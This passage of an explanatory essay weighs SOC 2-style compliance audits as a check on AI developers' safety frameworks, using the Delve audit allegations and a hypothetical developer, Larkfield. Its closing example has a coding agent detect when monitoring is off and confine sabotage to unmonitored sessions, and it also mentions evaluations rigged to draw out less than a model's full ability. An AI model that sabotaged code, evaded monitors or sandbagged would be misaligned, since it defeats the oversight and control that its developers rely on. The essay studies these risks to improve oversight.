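All 259 Type II reports also listed the same four controls as impossible to test because nothing had happened to trigger them. One was deleting customers' data after they leave, which would mean that none of the 259 companies lost a customer during the period. Even if each company had only a 5% chance of losing one, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be less than one in 500,000. Another was cybersecurity insurance, listed as untestable because there had been no incidents, although an auditor doesn't need an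 incident to check whether a company is insured.

Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that similar wording is normal because clients adopt a fixed set of controls. This reasonably explains why the lists of controls look alike, but not why the findings about what happened at 259 companies were identical. By Delve's own account, clients also receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, so it matters a great deal whether those drafts already contained results.

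Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting any automation that interacts with audits. He also said that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that the leak came from a targeted cyberattack. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory. These are an anonymous accuser's claims and a company's replies, not the findings of a court or regulator.

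The AICPA has since tightened its system of peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check samples of its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards. Reading one file often isn't enough to find the problem, so a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timeline, may compare about five examinations by different partners. A firm that fails may have to change how it manages quality or let an outsider review its finished work. Neither article names a firm that has been disciplined.

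The risk is somewhat different for AI safety reviews because, with about a dozen developers, nobody could make much money by producing thousands of identical reports. But a developer that wants to meet a legal requirement cheaply could still buy a superficial one. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an arrangement can also threaten an AICPA member's independence if it limits their ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or communicate deficiencies. Reviewers negotiating access to an AI company could face similar limits.

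Publishing reports should make poor work easier to catch. A customer with only one of the leaked reports might have noticed nothing odd, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many reports. Customers can rarely do this because SOC 2 reports normally circulate in private. If AI developers had to publish their reports, a journalist could quickly compare them.

### Do audited companies have fewer breaches?

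A good report should also predict something customers care about, such as fewer data breaches. The best available evidence comes from a different kind of audit. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2023) studied audits of public companies' accounts, in which auditors test the information systems that matter for financial reporting. Liu found that improvements in auditing reduced the likelihood of data breaches. The improvements were "plausibly exogenous", meaning that they probably didn't result from something else about the companies that also affected their security. This makes it more likely that the better audits caused the reduction.

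Liu's finding suggests that careful testing can have benefits beyond the systems an auditor is mainly interested in. It doesn't show that companies with a SOC 2 report are less likely to have a breach than companies without one, or that a clean report is a better sign than a qualified one.

There is much less research on SOC reports. *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents a large study of these audits and notes that recent surveys of audit research focus almost entirely on financial statements and don't cover SOC audits. A simple comparison of breach rates would also be hard to interpret. Companies that buy SOC 2 reports may be more careful than others, which would make the reports look more effective than they are, but they may also hold more valuable data and attract more attacks, which would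 have the opposite effect.

This research would be even harder to do for AI safety frameworks, because there are so few developers and catastrophes are rare. Researchers could instead look at less serious outcomes, such as whether developers with clean reports have fewer unmonitored agents or shorter gaps in their classifiers. They would need several years of reports that use the same definitions.

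### Deception and public expectations

Auditors are better at finding mistakes than lies. When someone forgets to close an account, it stays open where an auditor can find it. Someone trying to deceive the auditor can study what the auditor checks and arrange the records to match.

At Larkfield, for example, the head of evaluations might want a model to pass and quietly write instructions that bring out less than its full ability. The logs would still be complete and the dates correct. Two employees who agreed to lie could also defeat a control that depends on one checking the other. Larger samples wouldn't necessarily help, because a reviewer who checked all 46 of Larkfield's model versions could still miss one false record if it looked like the other 45.

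An AICPA standard for compliance examinations, quoted by DeepDelver, requires auditors to design their work to detect material noncompliance, whether intentional or accidental. But it requires only reasonable assurance. Only the highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels is meant to rule out significant deception.

Staff who know about the deception may give the reviewer the best chance of discovering it. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. An engineer who noticed the weak instructions might tell a reviewer in a private interview, particularly if the reviewer asked a specific question such as "Could you have got a higher score?"

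The public tends to expect more from an audit than the auditor has promised. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap, and SOC 2 has a mild version of it. Software vendors promise customers "compliance", a term that the Journal of Accountancy says auditors never use in SOC 2 examinations. As recently as April 2026, the journal's article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explained why a SOC 2 report isn't a certification.

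With AI, the misunderstanding could be much worse. Larkfield might announce in a press release that independent auditors had found no exceptions in its safety controls, and many people would take this to mean its models were safe. Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the risks of compliance reviews. Politicians might also feel less need to regulate a company that had apparently passed an examination.

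The reviewer can reduce this risk by stating the limits of the review next to the opinion. Larkfield could begin its public summary by explaining that the reviewer tested whether the company followed its own framework, but did not determine whether the framework is strict enough or whether the models are safe. The contract could require Larkfield to include that statement whenever it advertises the result. Some people would still misread the result, but Larkfield would have less opportunity to encourage the misreading.

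### Why compliance evidence is still necessary

A clean report doesn't prove that a developer's models are safe, but without evidence of compliance, it is hard to rely on the developer's other safety claims. Even an excellent evaluation that nobody runs won't detect a dangerous model. Anthropic's earlier risk assessment, for instance, might have been sound if its classifiers hadn't had an eleven-month gap.

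Testing whether a control operates can also expose a bad design. A reviewer who follows Larkfield's committee for a year might notice that it receives 300 pages of results the evening before each meeting, or that managers have waived the same rule nine times. Nine properly approved waivers would suggest that the rule is badly written or that nobody takes it seriously, even though they would not count as exceptions. xAI released a model that exceeded its limit for dishonesty, prompting outsiders to ask whether the limit measured anything important.

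People may also do better work when they expect someone to check it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees improved their performance when they anticipated an audit and became more accountable to colleagues and managers. But the improvement may be limited to what the auditor measures. If Larkfield's reviewer counts signatures, the company will probably get better at collecting signatures, and the work being signed off may not improve.

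Collecting evidence for a review can take time away from improving evaluations, because the people who keep the records are often the people who could improve the tests. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews take up the time of staff, senior managers and lawyers, and that some costs are the same regardless of the review's size. If Larkfield's six best evaluators spent two months a year collecting evidence for the reviewer, the company would lose a year of one person's work on better evaluations. Automatic logs would reduce the burden. Leaving trivial controls out of the review would also be sensible, even if they are the easiest to test.

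### What other methods would add

Three other methods address questions that a Type II review leaves open.

| Method | Main question | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type II review | Did the controls operate throughout the period? | A weak framework or an invalid test |
| Adequacy review | Is the framework, as carried out, enough? | Lapses, unless the reviewer sees records of conduct |
| Safety case | Why should anyone believe that this system's risk is acceptable? | False assumptions and missing evidence |
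| Adversarial testing | Can a determined attacker make the safeguards fail? | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |

Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers typically use in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). A Type II review would help with each to a different extent.

An inability argument, which is that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm, depends mainly on the quality of the evaluations. A Type II review can confirm that the developer ran the evaluations properly, but this proves little if the questions were wrong, as Larkfield's biology test shows.

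A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had dangerous capabilities. Type II evidence is most useful for this argument, because it fails if the safeguards are switched off. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A reviewer could check that staff followed the training procedure, but this is very weak evidence of how the model will behave in new situations.

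Larkfield might make a control argument for its coding agent, claiming that a monitoring system would catch the agent if it tried to sabotage the company's software. The Type II reviewer finds that the system was running for 98% of the agent's sessions. Adversarial testers try to insert 100 hidden flaws while the system is running, and it catches 90. If sabotage is equally likely in every session, and real sabotage is as easy to spot as the testers' attempts, the system would catch about 88% of it (0.98 × 0.90).

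The safety case has to explain why catching 88% is enough, perhaps because engineers also review every change to the most important code. An adequacy reviewer would judge whether that explanation is convincing and might also ask whether the agent can tell when monitoring is off. If it can, it could limit its sabotage to the unmonitored 2% of sessions, and the system might catch none of it.

Adversarial testing can't replace the other methods. In this example, the testers couldn't have known that the monitoring system was off for 2% of sessions, and the Type II reviewer wouldn't have known that the system missed one hidden flaw in ten when it was on.

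Larkfield could save money by having these teams share evidence. The adversarial testers could use the Type II reviewer's list of models to decide what to attack, and the Type II reviewer could use a successful attack to decide which control to examine next. The adequacy reviewer should see both sets of results, including any that Larkfield keeps out of the public version, before giving an opinion.
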